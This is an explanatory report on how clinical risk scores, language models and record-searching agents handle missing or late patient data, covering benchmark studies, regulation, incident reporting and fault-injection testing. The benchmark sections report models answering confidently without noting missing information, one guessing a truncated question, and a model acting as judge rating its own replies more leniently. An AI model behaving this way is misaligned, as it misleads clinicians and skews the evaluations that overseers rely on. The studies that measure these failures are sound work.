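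A ward risk score could have an age limit for each input, a fallback state that staff can see, a maximum time in that state and a stated condition for leaving it. Medtronic sets an age limit even for fingersticks and tells wearers not to calculate a dose from one taken more than 12 minutes ago. The Epic Deterioration Index, by contrast, can base a day of scores on one blood test.

Setting the limits would be harder on a ward. A glucose sensor sends readings on a fixed schedule, so a 20-minute gap means something is wrong. Lactate is measured only when staff order it, so a patient may go a week without a result. The software could instead start its timer when staff collect a sample, and warn them if the result is still pending after several hours. It could also monitor the whole laboratory feed. If a busy hospital normally receives hundreds of results an hour, 20 minutes without any suggests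 a broken interface, even though the same gap is normal for a single patient.

The number of inputs is another difficulty. COMPOSER uses 34 vital signs and laboratory results, and any of them could be missing. That makes about 17 billion combinations ($2^{34}$), too many to write a fallback rule for each. Grouping the inputs by laboratory, vital-sign and medication feed would leave eight combinations, few enough to define and test, but would not cover a single test that goes missing while the rest of its feed works.

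A pump also has a reasonable default, because insulin delivered near the wearer's usual basal rate is unlikely to be dangerous for an hour or two. A risk score has no comparable default, since substituting an average or earlier score could hide a patient's deterioration. Staff would have to assess the risk themselves, and they can't replace every missing input at the bedside.

The Omnipod's check on the effects of insulin would be the hardest to copy. A pump can usually detect within a few hours whether glucose has responded to a change in dose. A sepsis score has no direct effect on the patient, and successful treatment can make a correct alert look wrong.

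## Language models given incomplete or later-corrected patient information

An insulin pump can detect a gap because it is programmed to receive a glucose reading every five minutes, but a large language model has no list of expected inputs. It takes a passage of text, such as a patient's notes and results, and generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. If a creatinine result is stuck in an interface, the passage is one line shorter but still valid input, so the software returns a fluent answer at normal speed, with no error message.

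A language model will mention a missing result only if training has made it likely to do so. COMPOSER, by contrast, checks a patient's inputs with a separate calculation before it gives a score. Researchers can measure how a language model handles gaps by removing information and counting how often it still answers.

### Exam questions with information removed

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than the others, replaced a larger Gemini model after the study reached Google's daily limit on free requests.

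The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Most describe a patient and then ask for a diagnosis or the next step in care. In one condition, Afrasyab replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers is correct." In another, Afrasyab deleted the patient description and added an option stating that there was not enough information. Choosing any option other than the new one counted as an inappropriate confident answer. Each condition had 300 questions.

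| Model | Correct, intact question | Inappropriate, correct option removed | Inappropriate, patient description removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3% | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 92.0% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.3% | 7.7% | 12.7% |

The models' instructions included a warning that one option might read that the answer or the necessary information was missing. Hospital records include no such warning, so models may overlook gaps more often in practice.

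Some of the inappropriate answers are probably ordinary mistakes, because a model that wrongly chooses option B in the intact question will often choose B again after the correct option is removed. Grok 4.3 got 8.0% of the intact questions wrong, so removing the correct option may have added little to its 9.3% rate of inappropriate answers. Opus 4.8 got only 4.7% of the intact questions wrong, so most of its 15.7% rate must have come from the removal.

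Afrasyab writes that the results of the three larger models still overlap with 300 questions, which is true when the correct option is missing but not when the patient information is missing. With the patient information missing, the 95% interval is 18% to 27% for Opus 4.8 and 6% to 12% for Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3 handled missing patient information best but had the lowest accuracy on intact questions, so a hospital could not have used exam scores to identify it as the best model for this problem.

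On a second set of questions, MedMCQA, the models gave inappropriate answers 86% to 92% of the time when Afrasyab removed the context. Afrasyab treats these figures as an artefact, because MedMCQA questions are short and often need no context. For example, a model asked which vitamin prevents scurvy can correctly answer "vitamin C" without any patient information, but that answer would be scored as overconfident. A few MedQA questions may have the same problem, which would slightly inflate the last column of the table.

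All four models now have successors. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of five medical benchmarks, includes results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmarks cover clinical conversation, diagnosis, work in patient records, research computing and administration. None centres on deleted information, so a high score would not show that a newer model handles missing information better.

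### Messages cut off halfway

Multiple-choice questions can offer "not enough information" as an option, but in a conversation the model has to point out on its own that information is missing. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. GPT-5.5 judged the replies, and the failure rates were 6% for Opus 4.8, 14% for GPT-5.5 itself, 16% for Grok 4.3 and 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

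GPT-5.5 answered a truncated request for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression with a full plan and did not mention that important details might be missing. In another conversation, Gemini noted that the question seemed to have been cut off, then guessed the rest and answered confidently based on that guess.

Cutting a message in half is a rough imitation of missing data. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages and found that 24 stopped in the middle of a word, an obvious sign of missing text. Fourteen were still answerable, and seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where clinical uncertainty matters less. But a record usually still reads normally when a laboratory result is lost. Afrasyab considers this gap the hardest to notice and the most realistic, and recommends deleting one named clinical detail at a time in future tests.

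### Automated judges that pass too much

Researchers often have another language model judge whether a reply shows suitable uncertainty, because doctors' time is expensive. To check this practice, Afrasyab had all four models judge the replies, then compared their verdicts on 50 replies with those of a human panel. The panel, made up of Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians, accepted 27 replies and rejected 23 by majority vote.

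| Judge | Replies passed | Passed, but rejected by panel | Failed, but accepted by panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33 | 10 | 4 |

The panel found 46% of these replies overconfident, while the automated judges flagged about 24% on average. Failure rates like the 6% to 28% above are therefore probably too low. Using several judges helps only partly, since the stricter clinician rejected eight of the 31 replies that all four judges passed.

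The human standard is uncertain, since one clinician accepted 52% of the replies and the other 70%. Afrasyab agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 replies, so the majority verdict mostly reflects the stricter view. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous by the more lenient clinician's standard. The two clinicians may have had different policies. One doctor may want the software to ask for missing details before it advises, while another may accept advice with a clear warning about the gap.

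Models may also be too lenient when judging their own replies. The failure rate for GPT-5.5's replies was 14% when GPT-5.5 judged them and 30% when the other three models did. Part of this difference arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, although with only 50 conversations this could be chance.

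### No expressed doubt in failed answers

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven publicly available systems 32 real patient cases, mostly orthopaedic and nearly all with X-rays or scans. The systems included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are newer than the models in Afrasyab's study. An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed every grade.

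Only 47 answers passed. Sharma and colleagues report that none of the 177 failed answers included a statement of uncertainty, a request for better images or a refusal to answer. A doctor therefore could not have identified the bad answers by looking for signs of doubt. The paper doesn't report how often passing answers included doubt, so it is unclear whether the systems ever expressed it.

One answer suggests the finding is slightly overstated. DeepSeek Vision responded that a CT scan had not been uploaded, although the researchers had supplied it, and then failed the question. The scan may have been lost during the upload, or the model may have overlooked it. Either way, the response included a warning that data were missing, even if the researchers did not count it as doubt.

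Sharma and colleagues chose cases with features likely to mislead the software, and no doctors took the same test, so the 21% pass rate does not measure everyday accuracy. Most of the cases supplied the information needed for a correct answer, which makes the study better evidence about overconfidence than about missing data. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 models that is more relevant to missing data. The models were increasingly accurate with comprehensive information but still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking.

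### Revising an answer after a new finding

When a missing result arrives, the model should change its answer only as much as the result warrants. Medical educators have long tested this skill in doctors with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis and adds a finding. The doctor then rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, commonly from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

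Suppose the patient has chest pain, the proposed diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new finding is a normal oxygen level. Of ten experts, six answer −1, three answer 0 and one answers −2. Under the usual scoring, −1 earns a full point because it is the most common answer, 0 earns half a point, and −2 earns a sixth of a point.

PCMedProject's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a study by McCoy and colleagues (2025) that gave language models 750 such questions from ten international collections. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reported that the models often scored below senior residents because they were overconfident. In the example, one normal reading should make a clot somewhat less likely, but an overconfident model might answer −2 and nearly dismiss it.

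A script concordance question supplies the starting diagnosis, but a model used repeatedly on a ward may instead read its own earlier answer along with the new data. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) examined the effect of that earlier answer using the records of 2,000 intensive care patients. At up to four points in a patient's first day, a model estimated the patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the current record alone and once with its previous assessment included.

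Including the previous assessment made the estimate from Qwen3-8B, the main model tested, worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. In the same comparison with seven other models, the average error rose for every one. The largest increase among all eight models was 3.6 percentage points.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the current record fixed and replaced the previous estimate with an invented figure. Raising that figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. The record already summarised the patient's measurements since admission to intensive care, so the invented figure added no information about the patient, and the new estimate should not have changed.

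This matters for recovery from a data fault. Suppose a faulty oxygen reading produces an estimate of 80% when the right figure is 30%, and staff correct the reading before the next estimate six hours later. In the experiment, every 10 points in the earlier estimate moved the next one by about 3.05 points, so the new estimate would still be about 15 points too high. If the same share carried over each time, the error after $n$ more estimates would be

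$$50 \times 0.305^n \text{ percentage points},$$

or about 5 points after 12 hours and 1 point after 18. The data would have been correct throughout those hours. Zeng and Zhang measured only one step, so the later values are an extrapolation.

They also altered patients' breathing measurements to see how far the estimate moved:

| Size of the change | Patient worse | Patient better |
| --- | --- | --- |
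| Subtle | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

The estimates usually moved in the right direction, and they barely moved when the added information was irrelevant or repeated. But they rose more for bad news than they fell for good news, partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the difference remained for moderate and strong changes but reversed slightly for subtle ones. A model like this could be slow to lower its estimate once a patient recovers. However, the experiment does not establish how large each revision should be, and a doctor might reasonably react more strongly to a fall in oxygen than to an equal rise.

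The main weakness of the study is that Qwen3-8B predicted ventilation barely better than chance when given only the current record, with an AUROC of 0.545. A model that gets so little from the record may rely more on an earlier figure. All eight models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

Changing the instructions did not fix the problem. Telling the model to assess the current evidence first, or warning it that the previous estimate might be outdated, reduced that estimate's influence by less than 1.5 points. Neither made the estimates more accurate, and the warning made them slightly worse. Zeng and Zhang also tried a rule that used the previous assessment only when its effect matched a clear change in the patient's breathing. The rule kept the assessment in under 6% of cases and did not produce better estimates than the current record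 alone.

On this evidence, a hospital that corrects a result should give the model the corrected record in a new conversation rather than add the correction to the existing one. The evidence is indirect, because no model in the experiments or the script concordance tests was told that an earlier result had been wrong.

### Agents that retrieve their own data

In the tests so far, researchers chose what the model read. An agent is a language model that can also use other software, for example to search a patient's record or order a test. It can find missing information by searching again, but it can also lack information it needs because it never searched for it.

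*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors at Stanford. The agents worked in a copy of a record system that used the FHIR standard. The tasks were divided into 670 checkpoints, such as finding a laboratory value or placing the right order. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks.

Data retrieval accounted for 10% to 15% of each model's failed checkpoints, compared with about half for clinical reasoning. When Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely, they found that most retrieval failures occurred because the agent never retrieved the data. These percentages are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often retrieval fails. They may also understate the importance of retrieval, because an agent that misses a result can then fail a reasoning checkpoint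 that depends on it.

Newer models still make many errors on these tasks. In the tests for *InclusionMed*, ten leading models failed 912 of 6,700 PhysicianBench checkpoints, or 14%. About half of the failures were again errors in clinical reasoning.

*ART* (2026) reports that agents on another record benchmark, MedAgentBench, often missed laboratory values that were in the record. Others retrieved an older result when the task asked for the latest, because their search did not specify a sort order. These agents ended up with an outdated value, as happened with the stuck interface that left Monday's creatinine in place on Tuesday, but here the newer result was already in the database.

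In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), GPT-5.4 failed 20.2% of clean requests and 42.4% of noisy ones without any error from its tools. A hospital that monitored only error messages would have missed all of these failures.

### Empty results and failed queries

An agent that finds no creatinine result needs to know why. The reply from the record system often leaves several possibilities open:

| What the agent receives | What it may mean | Sensible next step |
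| --- | --- | --- |
| Error message | The search failed | Try again, then report that the data are unavailable |
| No entries | Nobody ordered the test | Say that there is no result |
| No entries | The result is pending | Look for an open order and search again later |
| No entries | The search used the wrong code or record type | Correct the search |
| As many entries as requested | There may be more | Raise the limit |

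Three of the five rows begin with the same reply. An agent that treats "no entries" as "no kidney problem" makes the same mistake as software that replaces a missing result with a normal value.

Small mistakes in a search can produce an empty reply. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) warns that one malformed search term can silently return nothing, and *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) found that agents frequently looked in the wrong type of record. The tools can also cause confusion. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a ClinicalTrials.gov search tool that reported success and returned an empty list when a trial had posted no results, leaving out the website's "No Results Posted" statement.

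In PhysicianBench, a failed search returns an error message, a search without matches returns "0 entries", and a reply too long to show in full comes with a note that some of it is missing. In one published run, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for up to 20 of a patient's diagnoses and received exactly 20. It then searched with a higher limit and received 47, but still misdiagnosed the type of adrenal disease.

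Two newer benchmarks deliberately introduce faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which tests general rather than medical agents, compares faults that produce an error message with a fault that silently changes a returned value. An agent can respond to an error message by trying another route, but it can detect a changed value only by noticing that it conflicts with other information.

*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) applies 806 faults to clinical tasks, including temporary outages, outdated or incomplete evidence, and data from the wrong patient. It also tests timeouts on actions that change the record. If an agent orders a blood test and the connection times out, the error message is the same whether or not the order went through. The agent should therefore check for the order and repeat it only if it is missing, to avoid creating a duplicate.

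*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* excludes runs in which the agent never uses the faulty tool, leaving 1,694 of 1,920 runs. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* includes such runs in its totals, so the two benchmarks' recovery rates are not directly comparable.

A delayed laboratory result is harder to test, because the agent's search works but the result is not yet in the record. PhysicianBench can't reproduce this delay, since its patient records change only when the agent adds something. In a hospital, an agent may finish its answer before the result arrives, so even if it had found the open order, something would need to prompt it to search again.

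## What regulators require and how failures are reported

European and American rules both require makers of medical software to plan for faults, but contain little about how soon the software must work correctly again. The main European texts are the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. In the United States, the FDA regulates decision-support software only if it counts as a medical device.

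### European rules on faults

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI, to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. If a hospital's interface fails to deliver a creatinine result on time, the maker of the risk score can't treat the problem as purely the hospital's. The maker must take technical and organisational measures, which may but need not include backup or fail-safe plans.

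The Medical Device Regulation has required something similar for longer. Section 17.1 of its Annex I requires software to perform repeatably and reliably. The maker must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible any risk or loss of performance resulting from a "single fault condition", the engineering term for the failure of one safeguard or the presence of one abnormal condition. A stuck laboratory interface would plausibly qualify. The annex separately requires makers to reduce risks from the way software interacts with the computer systems around it.

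The annex requires a device to have an alarm that signals a power failure if patients' safety depends on an external power supply. There is no matching rule for devices that depend on external data. Yet a risk score can keep producing numbers without its laboratory feed, whereas a device without power usually stops visibly.

Under the AI Act, a medical device that uses AI, or has AI as a safety component, is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to August 2, 2028. The duties for a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage, start on December 2, 2027. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to consider single faults. The details could still change,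 because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to apply the AI Act to medical devices less directly, through device law.

Boston's amiodarone alert would probably fall outside the AI Act, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Such an alert could still be a medical device in Europe. Separating rule-based software from AI makes little sense for data faults, since a changed drug code can stop either kind from raising an alert.

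Hospitals that use high-risk systems will have their own duties. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the maker. Where they control the input data, they must also ensure that the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. A hospital that changes a laboratory code could therefore share responsibility for any failure that results.

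### Which decision support the FDA regulates

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on where the line falls. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four of the law's criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns in signals such as an ECG.
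2. It displays or analyses medical information, either about the patient or more general, such as a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026. *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide* (Chen, 2026) reports that a revised version replaced it on January 29. According to Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the FDA issued the January 6 version without public comment and interpreted the exemption more broadly than in its 2022 guidance. The article also quotes the FDA's position that vital signs taken at separate moments generally do not form a "pattern", unlike continuous measurements. So a ward score based on vital signs from a nurse's rounds can meet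 the first criterion, but software that reads a glucose sensor every five minutes can't.

A ward score may still fail the fourth. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's view is that a professional may be unable to review a recommendation independently when a decision is time-critical. The agency has not defined "time-critical". Applied to the kinds of software in earlier sections, the criteria would probably give these results:

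| Software | Device? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder to order a yearly thyroid test | No | The doctor has time to check the reason |
| Daily estimate of infection risk later in the stay | Unclear | Depends on what counts as time-critical |
| Sepsis alert | Yes | Time-critical |
| Analysis of ECG recordings | Yes | Reads a pattern in a signal |
| Automated insulin dosing | Yes | Reads a continuous signal and doses the patient |

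Missing data affect the fourth criterion too. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog summary of the guidance, lists missing data, known limitations and uncertainty among the things that exempt software must explain to the clinician. A score that shows its creatinine result is missing therefore has a better claim to exemption than one that fills in a value without telling the clinician. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* points out that the FDA has authority only over software that meets the device definition. The agency does not review whether an exempt product shows the explanation when a data feed fails.

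### Draft advice on AI in devices

For software that counts as a device, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) advises manufacturers on what to submit for review and how to manage a product after release. It has sections on risk assessment, data management, validation and performance monitoring. The monitoring section matters most for lasting changes in a data source, because testing before sale can't cover them.

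The document is a draft and is not binding. Even a final version would mostly contain recommendations, since the FDA uses "should" in guidance for something it suggests but does not require. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, has said the agency plans a final version. An FDA agenda puts it on the "B-list", the lower of two priority levels.

Regulation of language models is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments until October 19. The paper considers how to test these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA paper raises the idea of monitoring the underlying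 general-purpose model as well as the manufacturer's own product. This could help detect whether a supplier's update has changed how the model handles missing or late data.

### Heart software and poor recordings

The FDA has written binding special controls for some heart software, as it has for insulin algorithms. In September 2026, it formally classified software that uses machine learning to flag possible heart conditions. The order took effect on September 11, but the classification had applied since August 3, 2023 (Blankenship, 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*). The classification began with Viz HCM, a program that checks ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

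FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets out the special controls that came with the 2023 decision. Several concern bad inputs:

- The test data must represent the range of data quality that the software is likely to meet in use.
- The manufacturer must show that the output is consistent over the full range of inputs.
- The documentation must describe how the software checks the quality of the incoming signal.
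- It must also describe every measure that limits the effect on accuracy when a component fails, including the parts that detect, analyse, display and store the signal.

The controls require testing with data of realistic quality, which should include some poor recordings. They do not explicitly require a test with a missing input. A manufacturer must describe its protection against a failed component, but the controls don't specify an experiment to make the component fail and measure the result.

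The main accuracy study of Viz HCM, software that looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in ECGs, did not measure how it handles recordings with a corrupt lead, where one of the 12 electrical views of the heart is unusable. The study used 3,196 ECGs from three hospitals, 291 of them from patients with the disease. The software found 68.4% of the cases and correctly cleared 99.1% of the other recordings. Reviewers had excluded ECGs with a corrupt lead, so these figures don't cover them, although loose or badly placed electrodes are an everyday problem. The manufacturer did test the effect of different ECG machines and described its signal checks, so the software may well reject such recordings safely.

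The label must also warn doctors not to rule out follow-up just because the software found nothing. This warning is sensible for a program that misses almost a third of cases, and it gives some protection if an ECG never reaches the software. However, it does not help a doctor tell whether the software analyzed the ECG and found nothing or never received it.

### Robustness without a recovery time

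Article 15, the software requirements in Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, and the 2023 heart-software controls don't set a maximum recovery time or prescribe a test for measuring recovery time. The FDA's controls for insulin algorithms come closer because they require manufacturers to show that treatment stays safe both when communication fails and when it returns.

Suppose a laboratory feed fails for three hours and two risk scores switch to a backup that uses only vital signs. When the feed returns, the first score reads the delayed results and is correct within five minutes. The second ignores late results and stays wrong until the next blood draw, 18 hours later. Both makers could point to a fail-safe plan, and these texts give no numerical limit that a regulator could use to reject the second score. The regulator could still argue that 18 hours is not "as resilient as possible",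 but it would have to argue this separately for each product.

Regulators have good reason not to set a single legal limit on how long data can be missing or late. Twenty minutes without glucose readings matters for an insulin pump, but a yearly thyroid reminder can be wrong for a day with little harm, so a limit strict enough for the pump would be needlessly strict for the reminder.

Regulators could instead require each manufacturer to state its own recovery time and how it tested it. The AI Act already requires manufacturers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use. The instructions must also state the level of robustness that the manufacturer has tested and that users can expect, but the Act does not define robustness as a recovery time. Technical standards could add that definition, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly to allow more time for standards.

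### How failures come to light

Regulators also depend on reports of harm. American law requires manufacturers to report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The European regulation gives them at most 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for a death. These deadlines start only when the manufacturer learns of the problem, so they don't shorten delays in discovering one, such as the two years the Philips service ran with a step of its analysis switched off.

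Hospitals can also report problems voluntarily. ECRI (2026) announced in August that its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports about medical technology since 1972, would explicitly accept suspected AI errors. The service is free and confidential, and covers errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when they identify a hazard.

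Alongside the announcement, ECRI published a survey of 124 people. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision, which is about 11 people if the percentage refers to the whole sample.

The survey counted people rather than outputs, so it can't show how often AI makes mistakes. Someone who saw one error in 10,000 outputs gave the same answer as someone who saw one every day. Most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, who hear about more problems than most staff but may use the tools less themselves. ECRI does not say how it chose the respondents or how many people declined to answer. Respondents judged for themselves what counted as an error, and the errors involved several kinds of software.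 AI scribes, which write notes from conversations, were the most commonly encountered tool at 37%, ahead of decision support built into the record at 31%.

The most useful figure may be the 35% who were unsure, because it shows that people whose job is to monitor safety often could not tell whether the software had misled anyone. If everyone who was unsure had met a wrong output, the share would be 66% instead of 31%.

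A reporting network will also miss many data faults because staff see wrong alerts but not missing ones, as the collection of 68 alert malfunctions showed. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* quotes Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at Rush in Chicago, who wants frontline staff to be constantly alert and to speak up when AI goes wrong. Staff can catch a strange recommendation this way, but they are much less likely to notice a score that stays at 4 when it should be 9.

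### Reviewing one failure at a time

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review a bad outcome without blaming individuals and decide what to change. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar conferences for clinical AI, including for near misses. Once someone detects a problem, staff would fill in a standard form and preserve the evidence. A group from several professions would then review the case and assign each corrective action to a named person with a deadline.

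The group classifies each case in four steps. Here is one of the paper's examples next to a hypothetical data fault. Patients with arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them.

| | Methotrexate refill | Delayed creatinine result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Incomplete medication history, and a pill bottle from elsewhere that suggested daily doses | A stuck interface |
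| Mechanism | The AI accepted the outside source and missed the danger | The software reused yesterday's value |
| Clinical pathway | An unsafe recommendation | No alert, so treatment started late |
| Corrective action | An automatic check of dose frequency, and review by a pharmacist | An age limit for creatinine, and a warning when a result is overdue |

Separating the trigger from the mechanism is useful for data faults because, if the hospital repaired only the interface, the software would make the same mistake the next time a result was late.

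In a review of this kind, the group needs to know what data the software had when it ran. By the time the group meets, the missing result is in the record, so running the software again may give the right answer. Mui and colleagues ask staff to preserve the AI's input and output, the software version and any logs. For a late result, the most important evidence is when each value was measured and when it arrived. The clinician's form has no separate field for these times, although investigators can add the logs and the source of the data.

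The proposal has been tested only lightly. Two reviewers classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who would be expected to understand the categories the same way. The cases were also short and clear. Mui and colleagues call for trials in real hospitals. Those trials would have to show that reviewers from outside the project agree and that the corrective actions prevent repeat failures.

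### Switching the software off

Sometimes a hospital needs to stop the software before it understands the fault. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that before launching an AI tool, Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders now design a way to shut it off. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that, where appropriate, the people overseeing a high-risk system can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

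Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in April 2020 shows why planning ahead helps. Someone must have the authority to stop the alerts at short notice, including at night, and staff have to know when the alerts are off. The hospital also has to decide how staff will look for sepsis without them.

Restarting a tool needs as much planning as stopping it. In Portland, nobody switched on the flu vaccination alert for two seasons because the analyst responsible was on leave. A hospital that turns off a sepsis score during a data fault could also forget to turn it back on, so the shut-off procedure should name who will restart the score and what check it must pass first.

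## How to test recovery and adaptation

Before a hospital restarts a score after a data fault, it needs to know that the score will handle the returning data correctly. It can test this in advance with fault injection, which means deliberately deleting, delaying or corrupting inputs to see how the system responds. A silent trial includes only the faults that happen to occur while it runs, and those may be few. In the invented hospital where 30 of 1,000 deteriorations happened during faults, the true sensitivity during faults could have been anywhere from 10% to 40%. A test on recorded data could insert a fault before each of the 1,000 deteriorations without putting any patient at risk. If the system then caught 200 of them, the range would narrow to about 18% to 23%.

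The procedure has six steps:

1. List every data source the system uses and the ways each could fail.
2. Write down the correct response to each fault, both while it lasts and after it ends.
3. Save the messages about real patients with their arrival times, and replay them to the system in that order.
4. Run each patient's stream once as recorded and once with a fault.
5. End the fault, deliver whatever it held back, and let the replay continue.
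6. Compare the outputs of the two runs until they agree and go on agreeing.

### Faults and correct responses

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method called HAZOP that helps with the list. Engineers take each output of a component and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. A lactate result is late if an interface is stuck, wrong if it is filed under another patient, and absent if the laboratory drops the tube. Those three words don't obviously cover messages that arrive twice or in the wrong order, so the hospital should ask about those too.

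Clinicians and engineers should agree on the correct responses before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, they may be tempted to accept whatever the system does. The law sets no general limit on recovery time, so they also have to choose their own limits.

| Fault | How to inject it | Correct response during the fault | Correct result afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One missing value | Delete one lactate result | Show that lactate is missing | Normal scores from the next result |
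| Loss of a whole feed | Drop all laboratory messages for three hours | Report the loss and enter a degraded mode | Same scores as without the fault |
| Delay | Hold one result for several hours | Show the test as pending, with the age of the old value | Result filed under its collection time |
| Wrong order | Deliver the noon result before the morning one | Keep the noon result as current | Morning result appears only in the history |
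| Duplicate | Send one message twice | Count one test | No change |
| Backlog | Release six hours of messages at once | Alert on each patient's current state, not on past ones | Queue empty within a stated time |
| Permanent code change | Rename the lactate code and never change it back | Report the unknown code | Same scores once someone adds the new code |

*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends fixed fallbacks for when a data feed is lost, such as using vital signs alone when a patient's notes are unavailable. Its advice on missing data covers switching to the fallback but not switching back, which needs a separate test.

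A backlog can keep data out of date for hours after an outage ends. Suppose a laboratory sends 300 results an hour and its interface is down for six hours, leaving 1,800 results waiting when it returns. If the software can process 600 results an hour while 300 new ones arrive, the queue shrinks by 300 an hour and takes another six hours to clear. The test should therefore start measuring recovery when the interface returns, because starting when the queue is empty would leave out half of the 12 hours staff spent without current data.

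Because the old code does not return after a permanent code change, the test measures how long the change goes unnoticed and whether the scores are right after someone has dealt with it. A change of units needs the same test. A lactate of 1.4 mmol/L is about 12.6 mg/dL, and software that reads the 12.6 as mmol/L will treat a healthy result as a sign of severe shock. A check for impossible values would not catch this, because some patients do have a lactate of 12.6 mmol/L.

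### Replaying patients by arrival time

A replay requires the arrival time of each message, which a research database may not include. A stream rebuilt from a research warehouse also contains corrections that staff made later, as the Michigan team found with its infection model. The safest source is a log of the live messages, including duplicates and corrections, which a hospital could collect during a silent trial.

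Replaying historical or generated data is an established way to test software that handles continuous data. In *An Exploratory Study of How Specialists Deal with Testing* (2019), 19 of the specialists surveyed had used this method. Most respondents (83%) thought it would help if the replay tool could also simulate problems such as lost, repeated, corrupt or delayed messages. One engineer from finance described replaying past data while services failed and restarted, then checking that the results still agreed.

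*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) lists tools for some of this testing. JENGA puts missing values and typing errors into a dataset, and Toxiproxy simulates poor network connections between programs. A tester can delay a single lactate result without them by setting a later arrival time in the recorded stream and leaving the collection time unchanged.

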